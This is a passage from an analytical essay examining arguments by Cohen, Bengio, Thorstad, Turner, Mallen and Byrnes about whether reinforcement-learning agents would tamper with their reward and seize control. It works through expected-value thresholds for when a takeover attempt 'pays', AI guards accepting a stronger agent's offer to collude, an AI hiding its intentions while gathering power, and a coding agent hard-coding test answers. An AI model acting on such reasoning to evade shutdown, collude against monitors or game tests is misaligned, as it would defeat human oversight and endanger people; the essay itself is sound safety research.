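It is easier to show that people would lose control than that they would lose all their energy. People with access to an off switch are a large risk to the agent, so even a rough calculation would favour taking control from them. The claim about energy depends on the agent pursuing reductions of one in a million or less in its chance of failure. An exact maximiser would pursue them, but a trained network could hardly learn to do so from experience, because telling such similar failure rates apart would take millions of trials. It would have to work out by planning that these reductions are worth pursuing.

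Giant engineering projects also carry risks. Cohen himself says that an agent at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ sure of its reward would become warier of doing things that have never been done. Such an agent would stop expanding once the next project would add more danger than it removed, which might happen before the agent had captured all the available energy.

### Assumptions 5 and 6: a way to win, and an agent able to win

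Cohen's fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough range of actions probably has some way to take over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find it. An agent that sends messages might have such a range, unlike a chess program limited to legal moves. Cohen is convinced by the argument that a sufficiently advanced AI could gain arbitrary power by talking to someone outside, even if it were otherwise isolated.

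One of Cohen's hosts objects that taking over the world is very hard, and that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it's hard, but he assumes only that a plan exists. Past failures are weak evidence against that assumption, since a more capable agent could find plans that people missed. Cohen doesn't offer a plan in reply or say how advanced the agent has to be. He thinks it plausible, though not particularly likely, that such agents are another 80 years away.

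The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible. Here the game is the struggle over energy, and humans are the suboptimal player. Cohen thinks this assumption is pretty clear, and it is for a long game that starts out even. But the strongest chess program would lose to a competent club player if it had only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces, even though winning would be possible in the sense that the club player could blunder badly enough. Humans start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the off switch. A capable enough agent may overcome that advantage, but nobody knows how capable it would have to be.

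A game of this kind also has a winner and a loser, whereas people and an AI might both do better by making a deal. The claim about energy rules out a deal because an agent that wants every joule wouldn't leave people enough to live on. If the agent wanted less, there would be more room to bargain.

In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the original version of the Decoder article, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* puts the chance of such a catastrophe above 35%. He divides up possible futures and assigns his own probabilities to them and to the assumptions, so the figure is only as reliable as those judgements.

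### When an attempt pays

An agent may expect more reward from honest work even if a takeover would probably succeed. Suppose that honest work yields 90% of the maximum reward for as long as the agent cares about, that a successful takeover yields the maximum, and that a failed attempt yields nothing because people switch the agent off. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward from an attempt is p times the maximum. This exceeds the reward from honest work only if p is above 0.9, so an agent with an 80% chance of success would do better to keep working.

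In this simple case the threshold equals the honest pay, so more generous pay raises it. Some researchers propose paying reward-seekers to cooperate for this reason. The threshold falls if people might switch the agent off even when it behaves well. If the honest pay is h, and the chance that people switch off a well-behaved agent at the start is s, honest work is worth h × (1 − s), and an attempt pays when

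p > h × (1 − s).

| Honest pay (h) | Chance of shutdown despite good behaviour (s) | Chance of success above which an attempt pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% |

If the agent thinks there is an even chance that people will switch it off, raising its reward from 0.9 to 0.99 barely moves the threshold. A promise to keep the agent running would move it much more.

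In practice the risk of shutdown builds up over time, so the agent's horizon also matters. If people switch off a well-behaved agent after D years on average, and the agent's horizon is T years, honest work is worth about h × D / (D + T). Suppose developers give honest work a reward of h = 0.9 and replace each system after about a year. An agent with a horizon of one month then needs an 83% chance of success for taking control to be worthwhile, while an agent with a horizon of ten years needs only 8%. Cohen's agent has a horizon of a million years. Even if people left it running for a thousand years on average, it would need less than a 0.1% chance.

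Lenient treatment after a failed attempt also lowers the threshold. If people caught the agent, corrected it and let it go on earning a reward of 0.5, an attempt would increase its expected reward if the chance of success was above 80%, rather than 90%.

These figures all assume a cap on reward. Cohen's box never displays more than 1, but a computer's memory can hold much larger numbers. If the training process accepted them, an agent that wrote 1,000,000 into its reward for a single step would collect at least as much as it could earn in a million steps of honest work. It would then gain from tampering briefly even if it was shut down afterwards, and no reward in the intended range would be enough to make honest work the better choice. A cap only helps if the agent can't remove it while tampering.

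### Why weaker agents would hold back

One of Cohen's hosts asks whether agents that are only somewhat advanced might cause smaller disasters. Cohen doubts it. He thinks people would switch off an agent that did anything that looked bad without taking over the world, so tampering would have too little chance of success to be a good way for it to get long-term reward.

This prediction is testable because it concerns systems that exist before a takeover is possible. If Cohen is right, agents that plan for long-term reward won't tamper openly while humans can still stop them. But the prediction assumes that the agent looks far enough ahead to care about shutdown, expects to keep running if it behaves, judges its chances accurately, and can't collect an enormous reward in one step. An agent that expects people to retire it tomorrow has almost nothing to lose, so it might tamper even if it is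 very unlikely to succeed. An agent that cares only about its current task might tamper whenever it expects people to find out only after the task ends, which is one reason the length of a language model's episodes matters.

If a weak agent tampered openly, as OpenAI's agents may have tried to do in the July 2026 attack, this would show that at least one of these conditions had failed. But a long record without incidents would be only weak evidence of safety, because a patient reward-maximiser and an agent with no interest in tampering would both leave the scorer alone.

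### Whether the agent could settle for less

The agent in the Hear This Idea discussion could break into the computer that runs it and keep the memory cell for its reward set to 1. A host argues that this is much easier than taking over the world and ought to happen first. Cohen replies that it isn't enough, because people could find the edit and restore the old program or run a different one the next day. He says that the edit alone doesn't have nearly maximal expected reward under any model of the world, because each model allows for people intervening. The edit could be optimal if the agent also prevented people from ever reversing it. An agent might make the edit early and hide it, but Cohen isn't much concerned with what happens before there are noticeable effects.

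The hosts also suggest that the agent might edit its own memory or beliefs. It might erase its memory of low rewards to make its average look better, or repair itself so that it again believed in the number on the box, as its designers wanted. Cohen answers that the agent judges these edits by how much reward it currently predicts from them. Forgetting low rewards doesn't raise any future reward. An agent that discarded the proximal model would give up a lot of reward if that model was right, so it has no reason to do so. This answer works for an agent that plans in this way, but developers who retrain a network can change its goals whether or not it would have chosen the change.

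Cohen's argument covers agents that maximise reward, and it doesn't rule out that someone could build an agent that wants only a certain amount of reward. An agent satisfied with a 99% chance of earning 0.9 a step wouldn't need a comet defence. But if people were likely to switch it off within the period it cared about, it might still need to control them to get that 99% chance. Cohen also expects future training algorithms to quickly discard policies that earn less reward than others, which would tend to select against agents with modest aims.

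### Other AIs as guards

Cohen thinks that using AIs not much more capable than humans to restrain a far more capable agent would make no difference. More capable AIs would be long-term planners too, so the first four assumptions would apply to them, and they would tamper with their own rewards if they could.

Cohen imagines the strongest agent making these guards an offer. It will run a program that creates a helper to take over the world and keep all of their rewards at the maximum forever. The guards only have to let it happen, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. Adding guards to watch the guards doesn't help, since the strongest agent can make them all the same offer. He expects two equally capable agents to cooperate as well, since most of what each would build, such as a comet defence, would protect them both.

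But a guard has to believe the offer. If it earns 0.9 by honest work and expects that to continue, it should accept only if it is more than 90% sure that the helper will succeed and keep its promise. Cohen's argument about security gives it reason for doubt, because an agent that can always use more energy has a reason to drop its allies when it no longer needs them. He has a partial answer. The promise takes the form of a program, which the guards could perhaps inspect, and holding a few extra memory cells at 1 takes little energy. Still, a weaker agent might be unable to check a program that a much stronger one wrote. The offer would also give no reason to help to a guard that considers only the next hour's reward, or to one that doesn't pursue reward at all.

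One host suggests building a second agent whose goal is to thwart the first. Cohen thinks the balance between them would be very unstable. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court, where the balls have to collide over the basket every time. He supposes that both agents act mainly by showing text to humans. If one of them convinced people that the other was out to get them, it would gain a huge advantage, whether or not it was the agent people ought to trust.

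### Thorstad's objection to the step from useful to pursued

Cohen's argument is related to a more general claim, instrumental convergence, that agents with many different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as power and survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of instrumental convergence tend to move too easily from a weak claim, that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, to much stronger ones. It doesn't follow from the weak claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power, and still less that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is what the argument for catastrophe requires.

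Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To expect a catastrophe from an AI, we would have to show that it cares so little about such things that it would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

This objection applies to the step between Cohen's fourth and fifth assumptions, from the fact that power would secure the reward to the claim that the agent would seek power. Cohen's agent has no goal besides maximising its reward, so it seeks power whenever an attempt would increase its expected reward. The argument about ever smaller gains in security also gives a reason why the agent would not stop at a little power. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't refute the conclusion for such an agent, but it does cast doubt on whether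 real systems will be like that.

The earlier calculation can show how much a second goal would matter. Suppose the agent is averse to disempowering humanity, and this lowers the value of a takeover by c, measured as a share of the maximum reward, but only if the takeover succeeds. A success is then worth 1 − c. If honest behavior earns 0.9 and there is no risk of shutdown, an attempt isn't worthwhile when c is above 0.1, even if success is certain. If there is a 90% chance that people will switch off a well-behaved agent, c has to exceed 0.91. A mild aversion is therefore enough when people treat the agent well, but an agent that expects shutdown needs a very strong one.

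Thorstad doubts that developers will build systems with such extreme indifference. He points out that language models show a good understanding of morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

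The exchange is good evidence that a modern model would understand the instruction. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would pursue, because a model that cared only about reward would also know that people approve of this answer. Cohen's magic box example already rules out misunderstanding as a cause of the problem, and his agent may know exactly what its designers wanted.

Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which other researchers have extended in several attempts to prove that power-seeking is common. In one example environment, an agent can enter either of two rooms, where it can move among several states, or a shutdown state it can never leave. The theorem shows that when a set of rewards is rearranged among the states, at least as many arrangements favour a room as favour shutdown, because a room offers more options. Thorstad objects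 that an agent maximises the rewards it actually has, so facts about rearranged rewards reveal little about what it will do.

He then imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there, so designers could make them safe by teaching them about it. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that Dreamland is much like shutdown, but if so, the number of available states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

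Cohen's argument avoids both objections because it starts from one goal, a high number recorded by the camera, instead of counting possible goals. Shutdown is bad for that goal because it ends the reward. This agent would choose Dreamland only if counting sheep there gave it high reward and nobody could stop that reward. The argument is less general, though, because it applies only to agents that pursue reward, or some other signal they can tamper with, over a long horizon.

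## Bengio's account of an AI that seizes its reward

In his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio makes an argument similar to Cohen's in a couple of sentences. He considers AI systems that realise they can cheat to maximise their reward, which he calls wireheading. Once a system has done this, he writes, its dominant goal may be to do anything that keeps the reward coming. Its other goals, including rules that people gave it to stop it from harming anyone, may become insignificant in comparison.

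Rules enforced by deducting reward would no longer constrain the AI, because it could cancel the deductions. Bengio doesn't explain why a stream of reward would also override an aversion to harming people, if training had instilled one.

The post also describes how a wireheading AI could emerge without anyone intending it. Thousands of researchers, engineers and hackers make small changes to AI systems, and people copy the most capable versions. Bengio worries that one of these systems might discover something like wireheading without people knowing, and that its own survival might then become its dominant goal. Nobody would copy an AI that wireheaded openly and stopped doing its job, so this selection would favor one that hid its wireheading and seemed to keep working.

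### The comparison with addiction

Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, but what an animal feels is pleasure and pain. Bengio compares pleasure to the letter of a law and survival to its spirit. A person addicted to drugs or food satisfies the letter but not the spirit. So does the animal in the wireheading experiments, which, according to Bengio, presses its lever until it dies of hunger or thirst.

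The electrode closely resembles reward tampering. The current reaches the brain's pleasure centre without passing through the animal's senses, much as an agent might write a 1 directly into the memory that holds its reward. Food addiction is closer to reward hacking, because the tongue and brain work as they evolved to, but a doughnut produces more reward than it should.

The analogy doesn't show how a takeover would begin. The animal does nothing to protect its lever, and it doesn't even eat, although staying alive would let it press for longer. Bengio notes that addiction destroys the addict, and says the danger from an AI is that the goals people set would come second to feeding the addiction. But an AI that behaved like the animal would neglect its tasks and let people switch it off. To threaten anyone, it would have to plan ahead, which the animal doesn't do. The experimenters also implanted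 the wire, so the case is no evidence that an AI would find a shortcut on its own.

### The comparison with companies

Companies do plan ahead, and Bengio thinks they are the closer analogy. He treats a company as a kind of artificial intelligence whose parts are people. Society wants it to supply useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to turn into an instruction a company can follow, so society settles for something like maximising profit within the law. Companies then look for loopholes. Some also lobby for laws that let them earn more without giving society more, and Bengio counts this as a form of wireheading because the company is influencing its own objective. He adds that a company can come to put survival above everything, even the law, with criminal organisations as the extreme case.

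Exploiting a loophole is hacking. Polluting and paying the fine, another of his examples, is neither hacking nor tampering, because the rule works as written and the penalty is too small. If a filter costs $5 million and the fine is $1 million, the company saves $4 million by openly breaking the law. Lobbying resembles tampering because it changes the rule that turns conduct into profit. But Everitt and colleagues count influence on a reward function as tampering only when it is inappropriate, and it is hard to say when lobbying is inappropriate. A company that tells legislators about a badly drafted law may be helping everyone.

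Bengio's analogy with companies also includes cases in which people fixed the rules, since he describes monopolies and pollution as problems that last until proper laws are in place. Cohen's argument implies that a sufficiently advanced agent would prevent such fixes. Companies often can't, partly because they depend on the society that regulates them. They need customers, banks and courts for their profits to be worth anything, and their employees can refuse orders or go to the police. An AI that could write its own reward would not need customers. Bengio allows for some of this difference by asking readers to imagine AI systems that are like companies, but are smarter than the largest ones and don't need people to carry out their actions.

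The history of companies is therefore fairly good evidence that a profit-maximiser with influence over its own rules will use that influence. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could correct a maximiser that didn't depend on them. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a later page on his website, Bengio argues that the imbalance of power is the deciding factor. Most people have roughly comparable abilities, and many weaker people can restrain a few stronger ones, for instance through democracy. He expects a slight mismatch between human intentions and an AI's objective to do more damage as the AI's advantage over people grows.

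### The grizzly bear and the memory location

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of what the blog post leaves out. It keeps the company analogy but compares legal tax avoidance to reward hacking and influence over the legal process to reward tampering. It also illustrates tampering with a bear cub whose trainer rewards good behaviour with fish. This works until the cub becomes a grizzly strong enough to take the fish out of the trainer's hands.

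For an AI, the fish is a number in a computer's memory. The theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the mechanism providing the reward lies outside the agent's environment. But a general-purpose agent acts in the same world as the computer that stores its rewards, so it might be able to reach that computer. The argument then goes as follows:

1. During training, people watch the AI closely, and it presumably has no chance to tamper. It gets reward by doing what they ask.
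2. It comes to understand reinforcement learning and how this runs on its own computer. It sees that in each past success, a memory location received a high value.
3. It concludes that if it controlled this location, it could get maximal reward at every time step, even when it couldn't satisfy a human request.
4. It foresees that people would stop it if they noticed. To keep its reward it has to prevent shutdown and secure electricity and spare parts, which may mean controlling much of society and its infrastructure.
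5. Until it has a workable plan for doing this, it hides its intentions and gathers power.

Cohen's agent holds up a card to find out where its reward comes from. Bengio's AI works this out from what it knows about machines, so it never has to run a test that might alert its operators. Bengio and his co-authors accept that this would take an advanced understanding of computing and machine learning, but they point out that AI companies are trying to build those skills.

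The third step also makes the gain from tampering larger than it is in Cohen's example. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for each finished task and a task takes 100 steps, averaging 0.01 a step. If tampering gave it a reward of 1 at every step, it would get 100 times as much. If good behaviour carried no risk of shutdown, attempting a takeover would give a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success was above 1%. The threshold would be 90% for an agent that earns 0.9 a step honestly. Tampering can give the AI this much only if the training process accepts a reward at every step, or if the AI can make it do so.

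Bengio and colleagues describe tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. They also argue that tampering is the "uniquely correct" way for the AI to generalise. Both claims can be true, because tampering can be a mistake by the designers' standard and correct as a way to get reward. But the second standard only matters if the AI is trying to get reward. In their own example of misgeneralisation, which resembles the game with the star, an agent that received reward for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level instead. It had learned neither the intended goal nor to pursue reward.

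Even if training can produce an agent like that, we need a separate reason to think the agent will want reward. The paper mostly assumes this. It says that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even if none ever come after release. The bear analogy makes this sound natural because bears like fish before any training, but a neural network has no interest in a number in memory unless training creates that interest. There may also be no such number after release, if the developers have stopped computing rewards. An AI that understood its training well enough for the second step would presumably know this, and would have to want the scoring restarted.

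The paper says that tampering is the optimal policy "under mild assumptions", and cites the 2022 paper for them. "Mild" seems generous, since those assumptions exclude chess programs and any agent with a short horizon. The paper defines reinforcement learning as maximising discounted future reward, but in its takeover passage the agent adds up rewards until the end of time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that had to wait 1,000 steps to take over would gain almost nothing from it. The paper also suggests restricting an AI to short-horizon plans as one way to reduce the danger.

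They also write that the possibility of future tampering would alone create a strong goal of self-preservation and incentives to deceive. If an agent earns 0.9 a step and thinks it has a 1% chance of ever being able to raise this to 1, that chance adds an expected 0.001 a step. The reward it already earns honestly is a far bigger reason to stay switched on. The claim about deception is stronger, because the agent may lose very little by hiding an intention, so a small expected gain could be enough.

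### What Bengio takes over from the 2022 paper

Compared with the six assumptions of Cohen and colleagues, Bengio's two versions have less support in places, and the later one replaces an assumption.

| Assumption in 2022 | Bengio, 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent guesses well about where its reward comes from | The AI "realizes" that it can cheat, with no account of how | It understands how its training runs on a computer |
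| 2. It plans, and values information | Assumes a goal-directed AI | Assumes long-term planning, with no need for a test |
| 3. It has no overwhelming bias towards the distal model | Not discussed | Replaced by the claim that tampering is the correct generalisation |
| 4. Testing is cheap | Not discussed | Not needed, since the AI reasons its way to the answer |
| 5. There is some way to take over | Security weaknesses and manipulation of people | Persuasion, hacking and other routes, with no prediction of the exact plan |
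| 6. An advanced agent beats a weaker one | Assumes an AI smarter than all humans | Expects a large imbalance of power |

The 2025 version preserves the third assumption least, although that assumption gives designers something to aim for. The 2025 version relies on the AI's understanding of computers, so it would exempt a chess program, as the 2022 argument does. But it doesn't consider whether an AI that understood everything might still treat the human request as its goal.

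Bengio's versions also leave out the magic box and its perfect measure of what people want. The 2025 paper says that a tampering AI gets around both the spirit and the letter of its goal, which means better rules would not solve the problem. The 2023 post could give the impression that they would, because it discusses loopholes and lobbying side by side.

The 2025 paper also considers whether people and an AI could make a deal instead of fighting. According to the paper, deals are stable when neither side can be sure of winning, as between two countries with nuclear weapons, but a deal with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI could take over.

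The AI in Bengio's account also seeks less than Cohen's, only enough control to keep its computer running and stop people from interfering. That might still lead it to disempower or eliminate them. The 2025 version is easier to defend because its argument for loss of control doesn't rely on Cohen's claim about energy.

### How sure each author is

Bengio attaches no probability to the reward route, whereas Cohen puts the overall chance of catastrophe above 35%. In the 2023 post Bengio says the severity of harm from a misaligned AI is unknown. In the FAQ he asks readers to estimate the probabilities of four events, including someone building an autonomous and dangerously misaligned AI, and multiplies them to get an overall risk. He does give a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman AI, while Cohen thought even 80 years plausible.

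In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors call tampering optimal and uniquely rational for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. But they say only that it is plausible that a capable enough agent would do it, and they label their takeover scenario speculative. They accept that present AI may be unable to overpower humanity, and the evidence they cite is of weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios. They argue for caution from the precautionary principle, which holds that people should evaluate a risk carefully before taking it when the harm could be extreme and the likelihood is unknown. Someone who thinks reward tampering is improbable could still accept that argument. Cohen's forecast is more vulnerable, because it fails if trained systems turn out not to pursue reward.

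In the FAQ, Bengio also says that reinforcement learning makes a language model try to please and convince the people who rate it, which may lead it to deceive them for reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Cohen also co-authored, develops a similar worry about "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. The paper traces this behaviour to imitation of human writers, which may pass on human drives, and to RLHF, which rewards answers for their effect on evaluators. Training could therefore select for answers that steer people, even if the model never represented its reward or planned to seize it. As a remedy, the paper proposes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

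## Whether training on reward makes a language model pursue reward

Neither Cohen nor Bengio shows that reinforcement learning produces an agent that pursues reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it usually doesn't. In his view, reward changes a network, but the changed network need not aim at reward. One of the hosts raises this objection with Cohen in the Hear This Idea interview.

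### Reward as a way of changing a network

*Models Don't Get Reward* compares RL to breeding dogs. Someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do, and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although none of them was ever given a biscuit for it. In the more common comparison, an owner trains a dog by giving it a biscuit for sitting, and the dog sits more often because it likes biscuits. Breeding differs from RL because it selects among whole animals, while RL adjusts the weights of one network. In both cases, though, an outside process uses the score to shape behavior, and the learner doesn't receive it.

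The essay applies this to the common worry that a language model will deceive its raters to get more reward. Raters may approve of answers that they would reject if they knew more, and training then makes such answers more likely, even if the model has no goal. Training may also give the model a goal that usually goes together with approval. The model might then deceive people on purpose to reach that goal, but it would not do so unless training had given it one.

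The essay also goes too far in claiming that the model's goal obviously won't be reward, since the model never observes any. People care about their reputation after death, which they will never observe, and a language model has read a great deal about how developers train language models.

Turner's own reasons are stronger. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as moving right in the game with the star. So high reward in training doesn't show that an agent has learned to aim at reward.

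Whether an agent learns to pursue reward also depends on which actions it tries. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent tries every action many times, which no agent in the real world could survive. An agent that has never pressed its own reward button has not been reinforced for pressing it. If it already cares about something else, and understands that pressing the button would change what it cares about, it has a reason to avoid it, much as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug.

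### One update, step by step

A simple invented example shows what a single update does. A coding agent can either fix a faulty function properly or hard-code the answers to the tests. Its network contains one computation that favours actions that make the code work, another that favours actions that score highly, and a narrow habit of hard-coding when the tests are visible.

Each computation has a strength w. On a given task it also has a direction x, which is 1 if it favours the repair, −1 if it favours hard-coding, and 0 if it plays no part. The chance that the agent repairs the function is

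P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)).

After the agent acts, the simplest training method changes each strength by

Δw = η × R × x × (1 − P) if the agent repaired the function, and
Δw = −η × R × x × P if it hard-coded the answers.

R is the reward, and η (eta) sets the step size, here 0.5. The strengths start at 0.4 for working code, 0.1 for pleasing the scorer, and 0 for the habit.

On the first task the tests are hidden and sound, so only a proper repair passes. Both broad computations favour the repair, the habit has no effect, and P is 62%. The agent repairs the function and earns a reward of 1. Each broad computation gains 0.5 × 1 × 0.38, or 0.19.

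On the second task the tests are visible and wrong, so only hard-coding passes. The computation for working code still favours the repair, but the other two favour hard-coding, and the agent has a 43% chance of choosing it. Suppose it hard-codes and earns a reward of 1.

| Computation favours | Strength at the start | After the rewarded repair | After the rewarded hard-coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
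| Whatever the scorer pays for | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Hard-coding when tests are visible | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

The reward of 1 enters the calculation only as a multiplier, and the update does not give the network a desire for it. The computation about the scorer grew because it already existed and happened to favour the rewarded actions. If the network had contained no such computation, x would have been 0 throughout and the update would have had nothing to strengthen.

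The hard-coding also strengthened the narrow habit by exactly as much as the computation about the scorer, so a model that games a test may have learned either. If the agent had repaired the function on the second task, it would have earned 0 and nothing would have changed. (Most real methods compare the reward with an average, so a failure would weaken whatever led to it.)

The agent's chance of hard-coding on tasks like the second has risen from 43% to 64%. On tasks like the first, its chance of making a proper repair is 71%, the same as before the hard-coding. A developer who looked only at tasks with sound tests would see no difference.

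Real networks don't have three labelled parts, but the example shows why it matters whether a model has any thoughts about reward when RL begins. Turner doubted that it would in 2022, when he was mostly thinking about robots that learn from scratch. He has since accepted that language models are different, because they learn from text about reward and reward-seeking AIs before RL starts. RL could then strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. He still predicts that, without further encouragement, ordinary RL won't produce a model whose main aim is reward.

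Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that such thoughts might be useful early on, because a model that knows what its raters look for and what mistakes language models tend to make can earn more reward on many different tasks.

### Cohen's replies

Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward", since people use it in different ways, and returns to the agent that has to work out the goal of each new video game as it plays. The agent has to treat some observation, probably the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and this is all Cohen means by reward. By his definition, the agent pursues reward even if it has no concept of reward and never sees the number used in training.

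A host describes how an agent learning to play Mario might come to pursue reward. Developers run many versions and adjust the network towards the best ones. No version pursues points at first, but after enough selection the best players watch the pixels that show the score. Cohen expects such an agent to try to interfere with its view of the score.

A language model never sees the score used in training, so Cohen's reply applies only if something else takes the place of the score on the screen. The model would have to learn its goal during the task from something it observes, be able to act on whatever produces that observation, and treat it as a real possibility that the observation is the goal and not just a clue to it.

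A coding agent meets most of these conditions. It reads the test results as it works, and it can often edit the tests. But a model that treats a passing test as evidence that the code works has no reason to fake a pass. A written request also usually states the goal, so the model has less to discover than a player starting an unfamiliar game. Cohen's reply fits better when the task is long and vague, such as building a website that makes a client happy, and the model has to learn what counts as success from the client's reactions.

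Even if every condition holds, the model would have a reason to tamper with the test results or the client's messages, which it can see, but not necessarily with the number stored on the developer's computer. Cohen thinks agents that see no reward after release will be of limited use in some contexts. If he is right, developers have a reason to give their models more feedback during use, which would make his argument apply more widely.

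In his simplest argument, Cohen says that if an agent collects far more reward than any person could, he would want tremendous evidence before believing that it wasn't trying to. But a chess program can win far more games than any person by trying to win rather than to get reward, as Cohen accepts. His argument shows that an extremely successful agent is probably aiming at something correlated with reward. To show that it is aiming at reward itself, we need to know how often one occurs without the other.

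If one training task in 100 has a faulty scorer, a model that does every task perfectly, as intended, scores 0.99, which may be well above what any person could score. If 30 in 100 have faulty scorers, the same model scores only 0.7, and a score near 1 would be strong evidence that the model takes the scorer into account.

The hosts also raise evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but most people don't make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and still acting on us. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, find which policies would do badly there, and correct them in advance. This works for systems that train on simulated situations. The language-model training that Lambert describes uses scores on answers the model has actually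 written, so it would correct a habit only if some training task exposed it.

Turner's claim also depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, records a counter-claim by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. This is clearly true of Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which is designed to pursue reward. Turner agrees about AIXI, but his claim concerns methods that only adjust a policy, as in the example above.

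The two kinds of system may be less distinct than this suggests, since a policy can learn to plan without being programmed to. Ngo and colleagues count a network as planning towards goals if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions would lead to them, and consistently uses these predictions to bring about the outcomes it favours. They consider it an open question how far existing networks do this. If a language model does plan in this way, Turner's argument is compatible with reward being the outcome it favours, but doesn't make that likely.

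### Different aims with the same score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes a way to predict which aims an AI is likely to have. His model assumes that a computation gains influence over an AI when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. He defines a motivation as a computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome.

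In Mallen's causal chain for a coding agent, the agent's actions affect how many tests pass and how the reward model scores the answer. These results determine the reward, which determines how much influence a computation has on the model that developers release. That influence then affects later outcomes, such as long-run power.

A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself, usually on the current episode. It is the main example of what Mallen calls fitness-seekers, a wider class that also includes models that aim to be selected for use. A schemer aims at something beyond its release. In one of Mallen's examples, it wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, so it performs well in training to gain influence after release. The last possibility, which Mallen calls a kludge, is a bundle of narrower aims and habits, such as passing tests, flattering the reward model, and hard-coding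 answers when a test is wrong.

All three could earn the highest possible score on every training task. Unless the scorer was perfect, a model that has exactly the goals its developers intended could not, because it would refuse to do the wrong thing on tasks where only the wrong thing earns that score.

Some aims earn high reward in training only while the model's options are limited. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If passing the tests is the only way to raise that number, it will work as hard as a reward-seeker. If it finds a way to edit the log without affecting the reward that training uses, it will do that instead and earn no reward. Training would then remove this desire, but it would not weaken a desire for the reward that training actually uses.

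If several aims fit the training record equally well, the record can't decide between them, as with the box and the camera. Other biases of training then have to decide, and Mallen lists several that pull in different directions:

- A single aim that covers every situation may take fewer of the network's weights to represent than a separate habit for each. This favours reward-seekers and schemers.
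- There is roughly one way to want reward but an enormous number of long-term goals that would lead a model to scheme. This favours schemers.
- A schemer has to work out that a high score serves its later goal. A reward-seeker can skip this step, and a habit is quicker still.
- A schemer also needs some way to recognise when it should stop pursuing reward. If training never calls for this, the ability may waste away and leave a reward-seeker.
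- Pretraining favours behaviour like that in human text, and developers can make the intended aim easy to learn by describing it clearly.

A bias toward simple goals could favor reward-seeking, while the number of possible scheming goals could favor scheming, and both effects could be large. Suppose each scheming goal takes ten more bits to specify than reward-seeking does. Each is then about 1,000 times less likely than reward-seeking, but if there are a million of them, schemers as a group are about 1,000 times more likely. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether a network's biases resemble counting bits at all, so this calculation can't settle which outcome is more likely.

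Mallen argues that varied training favors reward-seeking over a bundle of habits. No habit covers a new kind of task, so a model that works out what will score well does better, and training strengthens whatever general aim led it to do so. But if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, one habit for each may be enough.

Mallen doesn't expect training to find the highest-scoring behaviour. He thinks many current models finish RL without trying some of the hacks that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to the pretrained model. The order of events can also matter, because a model penalised early for a crude hack may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen accepts that if such accidents largely determine the outcome, his account won't predict much.

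In a later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen regrets not having stressed that his model also leaves out an AI's reflection on its aims, which he thinks might be the main influence on them. He also explains that aims matter even if the training behaviour is the same, because a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward when they became available, while a model that games tests out of a collection of habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy that nothing in its training resembled, such as taking over.

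### Byrnes's case that training favours scheming

Steven Byrnes thinks that RL pushes AIs towards scheming if developers take it far enough. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world. Examples include game scores, unit tests and the reward models of RLHF, and Byrnes thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist.

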